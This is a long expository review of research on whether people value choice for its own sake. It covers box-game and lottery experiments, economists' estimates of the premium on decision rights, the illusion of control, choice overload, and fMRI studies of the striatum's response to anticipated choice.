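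Adding the bonus improved the model for 33 of the 41 people who preferred the free option, and for 14 of the 16 who gave weight to the worse picture, even after allowing for the fact that an extra parameter always improves the fit somewhat. The bonus also worked better than a simple bias towards the free option that didn't affect the values people learned.

But the bonus measures the preference without explaining its source. The researchers estimated it from the same trials it is supposed to explain, so it is unsurprising that people with larger bonuses chose the free option more often. A desire for choice for its own sake would produce a bonus, and so would a lifetime of doing well by choosing. A learner that responded more to good outcomes than to bad ones after free choices would behave in much the same way.

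### Own choices against the computer's

In many experiments, people who choose also get something that suits them better. Bains, Spaulding and colleagues (2025), in *Providing choice enhances reading motivation*, showed 49 students pairs of book covers and let them choose which extract to read on half the trials. The students enjoyed the extracts slightly more when they chose (5.31 against 5.04 on a nine-point scale) and said they would pay more for the book (£8.55 against £7.99). This may be because they liked choosing or just because they avoided the books that looked dull.

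Shoval and colleagues avoided this problem in their two-box game by fixing the sequence of points. In their first experiment, 81% of students wanted to keep picking the boxes themselves. In a close repeat with 56 students, 88% did, which brings the combined figure to 83% of 163 people. That figure sometimes appears as the result of all six experiments, but the other four gave quite different numbers.

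Asking people to pick one or the other can exaggerate how many really care, because people who are indifferent still have to give an answer. In another version, 44 students decided on every trial whether to open one of four boxes or leave it to the computer. Leaving it to the computer cost no points and no time, yet they chose for themselves on 78% of trials. At the end, the experimenters asked how they would like to play another 20 rounds and allowed them to say that they didn't mind. Seventeen didn't mind, 23 wanted to choose and 4 wanted the computer to choose. So 85% of those with a preference wanted to choose, but that was only about half of the whole group. (Even the students who said they didn't mind had opened their own boxes on 69% of trials.)

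To find out how much of the preference people had learned over their lives, the researchers had 254 others read about the game without playing it, and 72% wanted to choose. Among those who believed they were about to play, 73% wanted to choose, compared with 83% of people who had played. Shoval and colleagues emphasise this ten-point difference, which they attribute to the process of choosing. But the preference was 23 points above an even split before playing and 33 points above it afterwards. By that reckoning, about 70% of the preference was there before people played.

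Even the ten points are uncertain, because people weren't randomly assigned to play or to imagine playing. Most of those who imagined playing took part online and could win a prize only by being among the top scorers, whereas the players came to a laboratory.

In the experiment with a distracting task, students had to remember how many points they had won on the previous trial. Afterwards, 66% wanted to choose, and they no longer reported enjoying their own choices more than the computer's. To check whether students gave up choosing to make the memory task easier, the experimenters told some of them that the next part would not include it, and 64% of that group wanted to choose. This makes it less likely that they were saving effort, though remembering how tiring the earlier part was could still have put them off choosing. All the students did the memory task at first, so the drop from 83%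 again comes from comparing different experiments.

Another group did the memory task while trying to pick boxes as randomly as possible, and only 45% wanted to keep picking. In the last experiment, 21 students opened boxes containing numbers for an arithmetic exercise. It made no difference to them which number they got, and only 11 wanted to choose. Shoval and colleagues conclude that selecting something is rewarding only when people act on a preference.

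That may be right, but people who want choice only as a means would behave the same way, because choosing is useless when there is nothing to gain. The arithmetic experiment is also too small to settle much. With 21 students, the true share who wanted to choose could be anywhere from 29% to 76%, which includes the 72% found among people who only read about the game. Picking at random is also hard work, and students found it harder to remember the points while doing it than while following the computer.

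The ratings from the first part of the game give a better clue about what people wanted. At that point, some students had only chosen for themselves and others had only followed the computer, so neither group could compare the two. The choosers reported more enjoyment (6.6 against 5.2 on the nine-point scale) but didn't feel significantly more in control (4.8 against 4.4). If these ratings are accurate, the students could enjoy choosing without feeling that it gave them much control.

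### The illusion of control

People might also want to choose because they wrongly believe their own picks do better. The best-known evidence comes from Langer, who in 1975 gave some people a lottery ticket and let others pick one. According to *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024), people who picked their ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it back, while those given one wanted $1.96.

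This large difference doesn't show that the pickers thought they were more likely to win. Klusowski and colleagues point out that the tickets had pictures of football players, letters or symbols, so people may have picked one they liked and been reluctant to part with it. It would also be particularly annoying to sell a ticket you had picked yourself and then see it win.

When Klusowski and colleagues asked people to bet on their lottery numbers, choosing the numbers didn't affect the bets as long as the odds were equal. In one lottery where every number had a 35% chance of winning, people with and without a choice both bet 18 cents on average. The test could have detected a difference, because in another version, where some numbers were better than others, people with a choice bet 25 cents and people without one bet 20.

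People who chose their own box did rate their chances slightly higher when asked for a percentage. With three closed boxes and one prize, they gave their box a 35.6% chance of winning, while people who hadn't chosen gave theirs 32.1%. Most people in both groups correctly said that the boxes were equally likely to win. The difference came from a minority who thought some boxes were luckier, like the people who favour the middle lottery ticket.

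Testing whether choosing creates such beliefs requires asking some people before they have a box. Monson and colleagues did this with 3,064 people. The share who thought the boxes had unequal chances was 20.7% before anyone had a box, 22.2% among people given one by the computer, and 22.0% among people who had chosen one. Superstition and gambling problems predicted these beliefs, but choosing didn't. The measure would miss a change in someone who first favoured the middle box and then favoured whichever box they chose, because they would count as believing the chances were unequal both times. Still, if choosing commonly made people overconfident, some of those who first thought the chances were equal should have changed their minds.

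The experiments on preference lead to the same conclusion. People who wanted to choose in the box game were no more likely than the rest to think that choosing had earned them more points. When people estimated how often the abstract pictures led to a reward, they were about equally accurate for the free and forced ones. People could still have an illusion of control that they can't report, but there is little sign of one in what they say or how they bet.

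A false impression of control may not be very motivating. In *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice*, Sullivan-Toole, Richey and Tricomi (2017) had students shoot aliens in a video game, using weapons that they charged by pressing a key rapidly. Sometimes students could pick between two weapons that needed about the same amount of work, so the choice gave them no real control over their effort. This choice seemed to increase their motivation only after they had also experienced choices that did let them control how hard they worked, as one would expect if people learn to value choosing from the occasions when it is useful.

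## Measuring what people will give up to decide for themselves

A preference that appears when payoffs are equal may still be very weak. In the test with abstract pictures, people preferred to choose until the forced picture gave rewards about 17% more often than the better of the pictures they could choose between, but the extra rewards had no material benefit. Economists have run similar tests with real money, usually by measuring what people would pay or give up to make a decision themselves.

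### How to price a decision

Here is an example with invented numbers. Maria sells cakes at a market, and either she or her colleague Tom will choose which stall to rent. She expects to earn £60 if she chooses and £50 if Tom does. An experimenter offers her money to let Tom choose. She turns down £12 and accepts £18, and further offers show that she is indifferent at £15. Making the decision herself is worth £10 to her in expected earnings, so

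premium = £15 − £10 = £5

Meemann (2023), in *On the economic value of decision rights*, calls the £10 the instrumental value of the decision and the £5 its intrinsic value.

The £10 is difficult to estimate because it has to reflect Maria's own beliefs and preferences. If she is overconfident and expects to earn £65, the decision is worth £15 to her and there is no premium. The same is true if she distrusts Tom and thinks he would earn only £45. If she dislikes risk, and Tom's earnings would be less certain than hers, his average of £50 might be worth only £46 to her, which leaves a premium of £1.

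The measured premium on deciding for oneself includes anything the experimenter forgets to subtract. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) make this criticism of economists who attribute otherwise puzzling behaviour, such as scientists accepting lower pay, to a taste for autonomy. The behaviour left unexplained by other factors could equally reflect an error in measuring one of them.

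### Bosses, quizzes and delegates

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had people play a boss who could keep a decision about a project or pass it to an assistant. Whoever made the decision also chose how much effort to pay for, and more effort raised the chance of success. The boss named the lowest effort from the assistant at which she would hand the decision over, so at that level, keeping it and handing it over should have been equally attractive to her.

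Keeping the decision and handing it over each amount to a gamble for the boss, with known odds and prizes. Later, she put a price on each gamble separately, with nobody deciding anything. If she had cared only about the money, the two prices would have matched. On average, bosses valued the gamble they would have got by handing over the decision 16.7% more than the one they got by keeping it, and a large majority of people valued the decision beyond its use to them.

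This design deals well with the three problems in Maria's case. Effort gave a stated chance of success, so there was no skill to be overconfident about. The boss's own prices already reflected her attitude to risk, and the minimum effort protected her against a lazy assistant. But her decision also affected the assistant's pay, so a boss who enjoyed power would also have kept the decision for herself. *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) found that people in six countries value influence over others' outcomes for its own sake. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira and colleagues) tried to separate power from two other motives, independence from others and self-reliance, in France and Japan. Only self-reliance made a significant difference in either country.

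*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) studied control without involving power. People said how likely they and a partner each were to answer a quiz question correctly, then chose which of the two to bet on. If they had wanted only money, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, given those beliefs. They did so 64.9% of the time, and on average gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings from the bets. Because the comparison uses people's own beliefs, neither overconfidence nor distrust of the partner can explain the difference, provided the beliefs are sincere. If people modestly understated their chances but bet according to what they really believed, their hidden confidence would look like a love of control. Attitudes to risk matter little as long as both bets carry the same prize, since the better bet is then the one more likely to win.

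In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) let people make a simple choice themselves or delegate it, with money to win in some cases and to lose in others. In both cases, people kept the choice more often than was good for their earnings. The researchers asked people how good they thought they were at the task and allowed for the answers, so neither overconfidence nor a lack of information explains the result. The most useful finding is that people seemed to know they were losing money by keeping the choice, which someone who had misjudged the odds would not know.

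### Choosing between two lotteries you like equally

Freundt, Herz and Kopp avoid the subtraction by using a decision that has no instrumental value. They first find two lotteries between which a person is indifferent, then ask what that person would pay to pick one of them.

In the first step, people made ten choices between two lotteries. One was fixed and paid 1,600 points with a 75% chance and 600 points otherwise, an average of 1,350. The other was equally likely to pay 600 points or a larger prize, which the computer raised or lowered to estimate the amount that would make the person indifferent between the two lotteries. A person who cares only about the average is indifferent when that prize is 2,100 points, and a cautious person needs a larger one.

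In the second step, people made ten more choices, each between "I choose" and "I delegate". Choosing cost, or sometimes earned, up to 600 points. Delegating was free, and an anonymous participant then picked the lottery. The delegate received a fixed payment, and neither pick could be worse for the person, who liked both lotteries equally.

The researchers ran this with 1,792 people on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and dropped 370 whose answers never settled on a point of indifference. The other 1,422 would give up 67 points on average to choose, or 5% of the lottery's value. Among them, 54% would give up points to choose, 27% would give up points to let the stranger choose, and 19% would give up none for either.

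That average comes largely from a group willing to pay much more than the rest. The median was only 12 points, less than 1% of the lottery's value. In money, the average was less than seven pence and the median about a penny. So most people in this experiment either didn't want to choose or would pay very little to do so, while those who would pay anything offered 184 points on average, or 14% of the lottery's value.

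The first step made people only approximately indifferent between the lotteries. For the 49% who made highly consistent choices in that step, the estimated prize was off by roughly 13 points. That prize comes up half the time, so the error is worth about 6.5 points on average. A stranger would pick the better lottery about half the time anyway, so choosing for oneself would gain only about 3 points. These people would pay 76 points on average to choose for themselves, far more than the error could justify, though a few points matter more against their median of 12.

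The researchers also checked which lottery people took after keeping the choice. These 743 people split almost evenly, 49.3% to 50.7%. This is reassuring about the method as a whole, but the same split would appear if half of them slightly preferred one lottery and half the other.

People who said on questionnaires that they liked being in control, or felt in control of their lives, would not pay noticeably more to choose for themselves. Trust in other people didn't predict how much they would pay either, as it should have if they were paying because they distrusted the delegate. Men would pay more than women, and risk-takers more than cautious people.

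To test whether people pay to choose on a whim because it costs them only pennies, the researchers repeated the experiment with about 120 students in Fribourg, who played for more money. The average price was 43 points, about a fifth of a Swiss franc, and the median was zero, though neither differed significantly from the online result. Meemann, who also let people buy the right to choose between two lotteries they had rated as equal, found that the premium was higher when the stakes and the risk were higher. This counts against the idea that people pay only because the amounts are small. But people may not have been quite indifferent between the lotteries, in which case choosing would be worth more money to them when the prizes were larger.

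### A stranger or a coin

Some people might pay to make a decision only because they don't want a stranger to make it, and would be happy to leave it to chance. Freundt and colleagues tested this by replacing the stranger with a coin toss for another 195 people. The average price fell by half, to 33 points, but 47% would still pay something.

So part of the premium seems to be a dislike of having someone else decide. People could have this dislike for its own sake, but it would be a different final desire from wanting choice. The remaining half isn't purely a desire for choice either, because some people may just dislike the extra layer of chance that a coin toss between two lotteries adds. On the other hand, a person who lets a coin decide has arguably still made a choice, by picking a fifty-fifty mixture of the two lotteries. If so, the experiment understates what people would pay to avoid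 losing the choice altogether.

The coin result is also hard to reconcile with the finding from France and Japan that independence from others made no significant difference. Meemann also compared human delegates with chance, and found that people mainly wanted to determine their own outcomes and objected to interference by others only when they stood to lose money. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which finding is right.

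### The German survey

People who sign up for paid experiments may be unusual. In *The Value of Choice*, Grüner and Rohde (2022) studied 3,984 people from a panel drawn at random from the German population. Each person chose among three lotteries decided by a coin toss. The safest paid €9 or €11, the middle one €7 or €14, and the riskiest €5 or €17. The researchers then paid out the lotteries of 750 participants drawn at random.

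Half the groups saw all the lotteries at once. The others first chose between one preselected lottery and the rest, and if they chose the rest, they then had to pick one of them. The setup is close to that of the nightclub experiments, in which people picked the same club more often when it came in a pair. The German participants instead picked the preselected lottery more often when it was offered alone (38%) than when they saw all the lotteries together (24%). Grüner and Rohde estimate that people valued a lottery about 10 cents, or 1.2%, more when taking it spared them a second choice.

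Carelessness explains some of this. A person who clicks at random will choose the first of three lotteries a third of the time, but will choose it half the time if it is set apart from the other two. Some people clearly weren't paying attention, because when the researchers added a fourth lottery that was at least as good as two of the others whichever way the coin fell, 39% of those who saw all four together still picked one of those two. But random clicking can't explain the whole effect. With the three basic lotteries, the share choosing the first one rose from about 29% to 42%, which would require about 80% of people to click at random. At least 27% of people would then have chosen each lottery in the one-step version, but only 20% chose the middle lottery when it came first.

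Others may have wanted to finish the survey sooner. The second choice took a median of 12 seconds, and giving up 10 cents to save 12 seconds amounts to €30 an hour, which is high but not absurd. But the difference hardly changed when Grüner and Rohde removed the fastest quarter of people.

They also estimate that 41% of people put a positive value on the second choice. This figure needs more caution than the 54% from Freundt and colleagues, who watched each person make ten decisions about whether to choose. Each German chose only one lottery, so the 41% depends on an assumption about how such values are spread across the population. People on the political right and people who scored high on openness to experience were more likely to take the preselected lottery. People who said they valued working independently were no less likely to take it than others.

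| Experiment | What happens if you don't choose | Average premium for choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Bartling and colleagues | An assistant decides | 16.7% |
| Owens and colleagues | You bet on a partner's answer | 8% to 15% |
| Freundt and colleagues, online | A stranger picks | 5% |
| Freundt and colleagues, students | Another student picks | 3% |
| Freundt and colleagues, coin | A coin toss picks | 2% |
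| Grüner and Rohde | You take a preselected lottery | −1% |

The percentages have slightly different bases, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Freundt and colleagues think their percentage is lower than the two above it because they removed more of the other motives. The negative figure at the bottom doesn't necessarily conflict with the rest, because the Germans who took the preselected lottery had still chosen it themselves over the others. They were putting a price on an additional choice, whereas the people online stood to lose the only choice they had.

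### Differences between countries

*A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt and Herz, 2025) used the lottery method with the general population of nine countries. People across these countries would pay to choose even when choosing had no practical benefit, but the strength of this preference differed greatly between countries. Within a country, people who put more weight on self-reliance and personal identity had stronger preferences for choosing. This agrees with the result from France and Japan, but not with the online experiment, where questionnaires about control and autonomy did not predict the preference.

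The differences between countries didn't follow measures of individualism, but they did seem to go with power distance, a measure of how people in a country see hierarchy. The differences also helped to predict how far companies in each country leave decisions to lower-level managers. These results are tentative. With only nine countries, a correlation has to be about 0.67 or stronger to be statistically significant, and countries that differ in their view of hierarchy also differ in wealth, schooling and much else.

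In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira and colleagues asked 4,902 people in ten countries to judge the opportunities open to others. Most of them valued freedom for its own sake, with little difference between countries. Judging that it is good for others to have options doesn't require giving anything up, so people could agree on that and still differ in how much they would give up for options of their own.

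### Too many jams

The best-known evidence that people dislike choice comes from a grocery shop in California. Iyengar and Lepper (2000), in *When Choice is Demotivating*, offered shoppers a tasting table with either 24 jams or 6. The larger display attracted 60% of passing shoppers and the smaller one 40%. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

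Later experiments often failed to find this *choice overload*. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between experiments. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice overload*, looked for the source of those differences and concluded that more options do put people off under some conditions, such as when the options are hard to compare or people don't know what they want.

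None of this is much evidence about whether people want choice for its own sake, because shoppers at both tables could choose. They were also more drawn to the table with more jams, and buying nothing was a choice too. Grüner and Rohde describe a closer test by Le Lec and Tarroux (2020). Participants said how much they would pay for access to sets of media websites, from which they would later pick one. On average, they valued a set less than they valued the best website in it, and only 25% to 30% put a positive value on having the choice. They may have feared picking badly later, or marked down any set that contained a website they disapproved of.

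### What a refusal shows

Suppose Maria would pay £5 to choose the stall, other things being equal, but choosing would leave her worrying all day that she had picked the wrong one, and she would pay £8 to avoid that. She will therefore pay £3 to have Tom choose. That £3 combines her desire to choose with her dread of the worry, so we can't tell from it how strong either is. The 27% who would pay a stranger to choose for them may likewise still have a final desire for choice that something else outweighs, and the same could be true of the pigeons that avoided a route with a poor but tempting alternative. In another experiment that Grüner and Rohde mention, Botti and colleagues gave people imaginary choices among things they disliked. Choosing no longer made people more satisfied with what they got, but they still preferred to make the choice themselves.

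Some of the 27% may have wanted to mix two lotteries they liked about equally, rather than to avoid choosing. Other economists have found that 29% of people will pay for a coin to pick between lotteries. Freundt and colleagues found the most refusals, 34%, among people whose earlier choices were fairly but not perfectly consistent, as one would expect of people who like to switch between options that are close.

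The 19% with a price of zero are harder to reconcile with a universal desire for choice. It would be odd for a desire to choose and a dread of choosing to cancel out to within a penny in so many people, so more likely they didn't care about this particular choice. They could still have a final desire for choice, because such a desire, like hunger, can be satisfied for a time. Freundt and colleagues suggest that one more choice may be worth less to people who already make plenty of their own decisions.

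Refusals count against a final desire for choice only if they continue once the burdens of choosing are removed. A tester could make the choice quick, hide the result of the other option so that people have less to regret, and keep them from choosing anything for a while beforehand. If people have a final desire for choice, the amount they will pay to choose should rise with each change and end up above zero. If the same people still won't pay even a penny, any such desire is too weak to matter. If other people pay only when they think choosing will get them something, and stop once they learn it won't, their desire was instrumental.

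The coin experiment was a partial version of such a test, since the lotteries were equal and no other person was involved. The 97 people with the most consistent choices would give up an average of 15 points to decide for themselves, which was about 1% of the lottery's value and not significantly different from zero. But this group is small, and if the amounts they would give up varied as much as everyone else's, the true average could be anywhere from about −19 to 48 points.

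## Reading the brain's reward responses to choice

We can't tell why someone wants to choose just from how much they give up to do it. A person who gives up 67 points to pick a lottery may enjoy picking, or may expect a better result from it. Neuroscientists have looked for the reason by scanning people's brains when they learn that a choice is coming. Some argue that if the prospect of choosing produces the same activity as the prospect of money, then choosing is itself a reward.

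### What a scan measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in the oxygen carried by the blood. When neurons in one part of the brain become more active, extra oxygen-rich blood flows there over the next few seconds, which slightly alters the magnetic signal the scanner detects. The method is slow and coarse. Kool, Getz and Botvinick (2013), in *Neural Representation of Reward Probability*, took a picture of the brain every two seconds at a resolution of three millimetres, so each point averaged over a great many neurons. A single picture means little by itself, so researchers compare two kinds of trial that should differ in only one way and look for places where the signal is stronger in one than in the other.

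Researchers studying choice look first at the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain whose activity rises with expected and received reward. Schultz (2015) explains in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* that dopamine neurons send prediction error signals to the striatum and the frontal cortex. fMRI scans detect changes in blood oxygen, not the dopamine itself.

The scans by Kool and colleagues show a reward response in the ventral striatum. People watched spinners with a green winning sector, which varied in size, and won $1 or lost 90 cents. Activity in the region was higher when a spinner with a large winning sector appeared. Once the arrow stopped, activity was higher after a win than after a loss, and higher still if the winning sector had been small. The region therefore responded first to good prospects and then to results that were better than expected.

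### Waiting for a choice

In *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, Leotti and Delgado (2011) had people play a game with a yellow card and a blue card. At the start of each trial, a symbol showed whether the person or the computer would pick a card. The two colours paid equally well, so people could not earn more by picking. They still said they preferred the symbol that signalled a choice, and their ventral striatum was more active when they expected to choose.

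But equal payoffs don't guarantee equal expectations. Someone who suspects that one colour pays better will be glad of the chance to pick it, even if the suspicion is wrong. Delgado told the Ottawa Citizen that people get excited when they think rewards depend on what they do, because they might be able to improve their situation. That is a good reason to value choice as a means to better rewards, but it doesn't explain why people would value choice for its own sake.

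The follow-up suggests that the response depends on what people could win or lose. Leotti and Delgado (2014), in *The Value of Exercising Control Over Monetary Gains and Losses*, mixed trials where people could win money with trials where they could lose it. When they could win, people again liked the choice symbol better and their ventral striatum was more active. When they could lose, neither difference appeared on average, although people who preferred to choose tended to show the brain response too. In a second experiment with only losses, both differences reappeared.

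If people enjoyed choosing for its own sake, one might expect them to enjoy it on every kind of trial. One explanation for the gap is that losing nothing, the best possible result on a losing trial, looks poor beside a win but quite good when every trial threatens a loss. The choice symbol would then be attractive when it offers a chance at something that feels like a success. Another explanation is that people did want to choose on the losing trials but dreaded having themselves to blame, and the two feelings cancelled out. The experiment can't settle this, partly because it is unclear what people counted as a loss. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain*, a paper on trading freedom for economic security, criticizes the experiment for giving people no target or other reference point from which to tell a net loss from a gain.

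### The larger repeat

Blood oxygen changes so slowly that the brain's response to a symbol can overlap with its response to the reward a few seconds later. Romaniuk, Sandu and colleagues (2019), in *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning and Its Relationship to Mood*, thought that the 2011 task had not clearly separated the two. They added a random delay of 1.5 to 4 seconds between picking a card and seeing the result, and scanned 122 healthy people with a median age of 62.

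Activity in the striatum was again higher when people expected to choose. It was strongest in the putamen, which extends beyond the ventral striatum. The insula and the cingulate cortex, which help people notice what matters and control their actions, also responded. Afterwards, 93% of participants said they preferred making their own choices.

But in this version, choosing was useful. To study learning, the researchers made the yellow card give 100 points 80% of the time and the blue card only 20%. The computer copied each person's own picks three trials later to keep earnings similar, but the median person still earned only about 62 points on trials without a choice for every 100 on choice trials. A region that follows expected reward should therefore have responded more to the choice symbol even in people who didn't care about choosing. Romaniuk and colleagues adjusted for differences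 between people in the size of this gap, but this doesn't necessarily remove the effect of a gap that most people shared.

The same problem affects their finding about mood. People with more depressive symptoms showed a weaker response to the choice symbol in the left putamen. A person one standard deviation higher in symptoms had a response about 0.37 standard deviations lower. None of the participants had ever had a major mental illness, and the median score was 3 out of 27, so these were mostly differences between few symptoms and very few. The researchers suggest that choice may be less attractive or less important to people in low spirits. They also note that depressed people tend to respond less to rewards in general. Since the choice symbol predicted more points, the weaker response could have been to the points rather than to the choice.

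The repeat confirms the basic pattern in a far larger group than most scanning experiments have. It can't confirm that people were responding to choice, and the original task was better in this respect because its cards were equal.

### More options to choose from

In 2013, Fujiwara and colleagues varied how many options people had. Participants picked between a sum of money and a number, which was how many everyday items they could later choose from. The more items they could choose from, the more money the choice was worth to them.

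Valuing choice is partly good sense. Suppose an item is equally likely to be worth anything from €0 to €10 to you. A single item is then worth €5 on average, the better of two €6.67, and the best of four €8. Fujiwara and colleagues therefore compared the value of the items with what people would give up for the opportunity to choose. Some people valued the opportunity more than the improved chance of getting something they liked.

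Activity in the middle of the striatum rose with the value of the opportunity to choose, but it also rose with the value of the items, so it can't be a signal for choice in particular. Activity in the dorsolateral striatum, which is higher up and towards the side, didn't follow the value of the items, and it was higher when people valued the opportunity to choose more than they valued the items. This finding is more specific to choice than those from the other scans, but it depends on a subtraction, so it has the same weakness as the economists' prices.

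### Learning more from rewards one has chosen

Cockburn, Collins and Frank (2014), in *A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice*, link the striatum to choice in another way. They think people learn more from a pleasant surprise when it follows their own choice, and so come to overrate what they choose.

According to Brown University (2014), 80 people saw Japanese characters that each won or lost a point, with chances of winning from 20% to 80%. With one set of six characters, people picked from pairs. With another set of six, the computer marked the character they had to take. This second set was yoked to the first: the computer repeated every pick the person had made, so each freely chosen character had a counterpart with an equivalent record. Then people saw the characters in new pairs and had to pick the one more likely to win.

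Participants tended to pick the characters they had chosen before over the equally good counterparts, but only among the three that won more often than they lost. Niv, Langdon and Radulescu (2015), in *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia*, explain why this is better evidence than the usual comparison between chosen and rejected items. Using equally good counterparts avoids the problem that people may rate a chosen item higher because they already liked it slightly better, and only worked that out when they had to choose.

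The learning rule that Munuera and colleagues used shows how the overrating could arise. Suppose that after free choices, a person's estimate of how often an option pays moves 30% of the way towards 1 with each reward, but only 10% of the way towards 0 without one. If the option really pays half the time and the estimate starts at 0.5, one reward raises it to 0.65, and one disappointment then lowers it only to 0.585. The estimate keeps drifting up until the two kinds of step are the same size. That happens at 0.75, where a reward adds 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 and a disappointment takes away 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. For an option that pays with probability p, the average estimate settles at

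0.3p ÷ (0.3p + 0.1(1 − p))

Suppose that after forced picks the person learns equally from good and bad results, so the estimate settles at the true rate. These learning rates are made up for illustration.

| True chance of reward | Estimate after forced picks | Estimate after free picks | Overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
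| 60% | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

When a reward is certain, there are no disappointments to underweight, so this rule produces no overrating. It can't explain why people in the experiments by Munuera and colleagues preferred the free option when the best pictures always gave a reward.

The rule also fails to predict some of Cockburn's results. According to the table, people should overrate a character that wins 20% of the time more than one that wins 80% of the time, but they showed no bias towards the poor characters. One possible reason is that people seldom picked them, so a bias had little time to build up.

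The model Cockburn and colleagues used does better because it is more complicated. It has a "go" pathway that makes a person more likely to take an option and a "no-go" pathway that makes them less likely to. A pleasant surprise strengthens "go" and weakens "no-go" more after a free choice than after a forced one. In the kind of model they built on, each pathway also changes in proportion to its current strength. Gains in the "go" pathway therefore build on themselves for options that often win but stay small for options that often lose, which helps confine the bias to good options.

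In such a model, the bias can persist even when the reward is certain. The surprises stop once the person fully expects the reward, but the pathways keep the strength they gained before then. If free choice boosts those gains without making the expectation rise faster, a freely chosen picture could keep an advantage permanently. This would explain why people pick one picture over another, but the people in Munuera's experiments were picking between a route with a choice and a route without one. The picture's advantage would have to transfer to the route that led to it. So the preference with sure rewards still needs another explanation, such as the free-choice bonus or a liking for choice.

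Cockburn's participants were also trying to name the likelier winner, so their bias looks like a mistake about reward. People who like choosing because of such a mistake like it as a means to reward. Cockburn and colleagues call the extra value of chosen things a by-product of how the brain learns. Dopamine reaches much of the striatum at once, and they propose that one brain structure both releases the selected action and amplifies the dopamine signal, so that learning happens mainly in the connections that produced the action.

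The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the bias. Cockburn and colleagues tested people for variants of DARPP-32, a gene that affects how cells in the striatum respond to dopamine. People with one variant showed the most bias for the characters that won 80% of the time, while the others showed the most bias for those that won 60% of the time. The model could reproduce this pattern. But eighty people is a small group for linking one gene to behaviour, and Niv and colleagues point out that the gene probably doesn't alter the free-choice boost itself, so the result can't show how the boost works.

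As an alternative explanation, they suggest that people may pay more attention to the characters and the results when they have to earn points by picking well than when they are following instructions. They also consider whether an option's value fluctuates at random in a person's mind, so that people pick it when it happens to seem high. They reject this explanation because it would have produced the largest bias among the poor characters.

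The scans by Romaniuk and colleagues partly test whether free choice amplifies only good surprises, because they also covered the moment when people saw their results. In the larger replication, the substantia nigra, where many dopamine neurons sit, was more active after people's own picks than after the computer's. If free choice amplifies only good surprises, this difference should have been larger for wins, but it did not change significantly. Winning significantly changed the effect of choosing only in the right frontal cortex, where the response was stronger when people had picked for themselves and won nothing. That fits attention or regret at least as well as a boost for good outcomes, though a scan can easily miss a small effect in a small structure.

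### What else makes the striatum respond

To conclude from a response in the ventral striatum that people find choice rewarding in itself, one needs to know how often the region responds for other reasons. Suppose it responds in 90% of experiments where people want the announced thing for its own sake, and in 80% of those where they only expect it to bring money. These numbers are invented. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand should, after seeing a response, give the first a probability of

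0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

which is hardly any change. The scan would be much more informative if the region rarely responded to things people want as a means, but money is a means, and it is the standard way of making the ventral striatum respond.

The prospect of controlling something unpleasant also seems to trigger a reward response. Wade-Bohleber, Haugg and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex*, scanned 25 adults who listened to sounds, half of them unpleasant, such as scraping metal. Before each sound, an arrow indicated whether pressing a button could affect how long it lasted, though pressing it never did. People had to press the same button either way, so they had no more options when they expected control than when they didn't. Their ventral striatum was still more active when they expected control. This could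 be a response to control itself, but people who believed the arrow also had reason to hope for shorter unpleasant sounds.

Another possibility is that the choice symbol had become a conditioned reinforcer, like the light that rats press a lever to see, because good results had followed it. In their account of perceived control, Ly and colleagues allow that choice may be appealing in itself and that prediction errors after successful actions may teach people to prefer it. Romaniuk and colleagues looked for this kind of learning using a model in which the two symbols gained value from the points that followed them. Brain activity tracked the model's values no more closely for one symbol than for the other. They acknowledge that the model may have been poor, so the result doesn't rule out learned value.

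Arousal is another possible explanation. A person who has just learned that they must choose has to get ready to compare and decide, while a person waiting for the computer to choose can relax. The activity in the insula and cingulate cortex is what one would expect from this preparation, which may also explain some of the activity in the striatum.

One result counts against the idea that choosing raises expectations in the brain's reward system. Kool and colleagues told people, truthfully, that three spinners were equally likely to win. People picked one, and half the time the computer replaced it with another. In a first experiment, 14 people reported a stronger gut feeling that they would win when the computer kept their pick, as if the winning sector had been 4.6 percentage points larger. If choosing also raised expectations in the ventral striatum, the response there to a win should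 have been smaller, because the win would have been less surprising. But in the 27 people whose scans the researchers analysed, the response when the arrow stopped was practically the same whether the computer had kept or replaced their pick.

The 27 participants never rated their gut feelings, so they may not have felt any extra confidence. Two effects could also have cancelled out, since optimism should shrink the response to a win and the boost proposed by Cockburn and colleagues should enlarge it. With those reservations, the experiment makes it a little less likely that people's striatum responds to a coming choice because they overestimate the odds. It doesn't address cases like the larger repeat, where people correctly expected more from choosing.

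### A scan that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would begin with two cards that both always pay €1. People would know this from the instructions and practice. On free trials they would pick a card, and on forced trials they would take the one assigned to them. Neither kind of trial could then yield more money or information than the other, or allow a worse mistake, so a stronger response to the choice symbol could not come from expecting a better outcome.

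The forced trials would also need to be as demanding as the free ones. Instead of marking the assigned card, the computer could show a number on each card and require people to take the one with the larger number. They would then have to compare two cards and press a key in time, but would have nothing to decide. The experimenters could adjust the difficulty until people took equally long on both kinds of trial, and measure pupil size and heart rate to check that they were equally alert. If the ventral striatum still responded more to the choice symbol, preparation would be an unlikely explanation.

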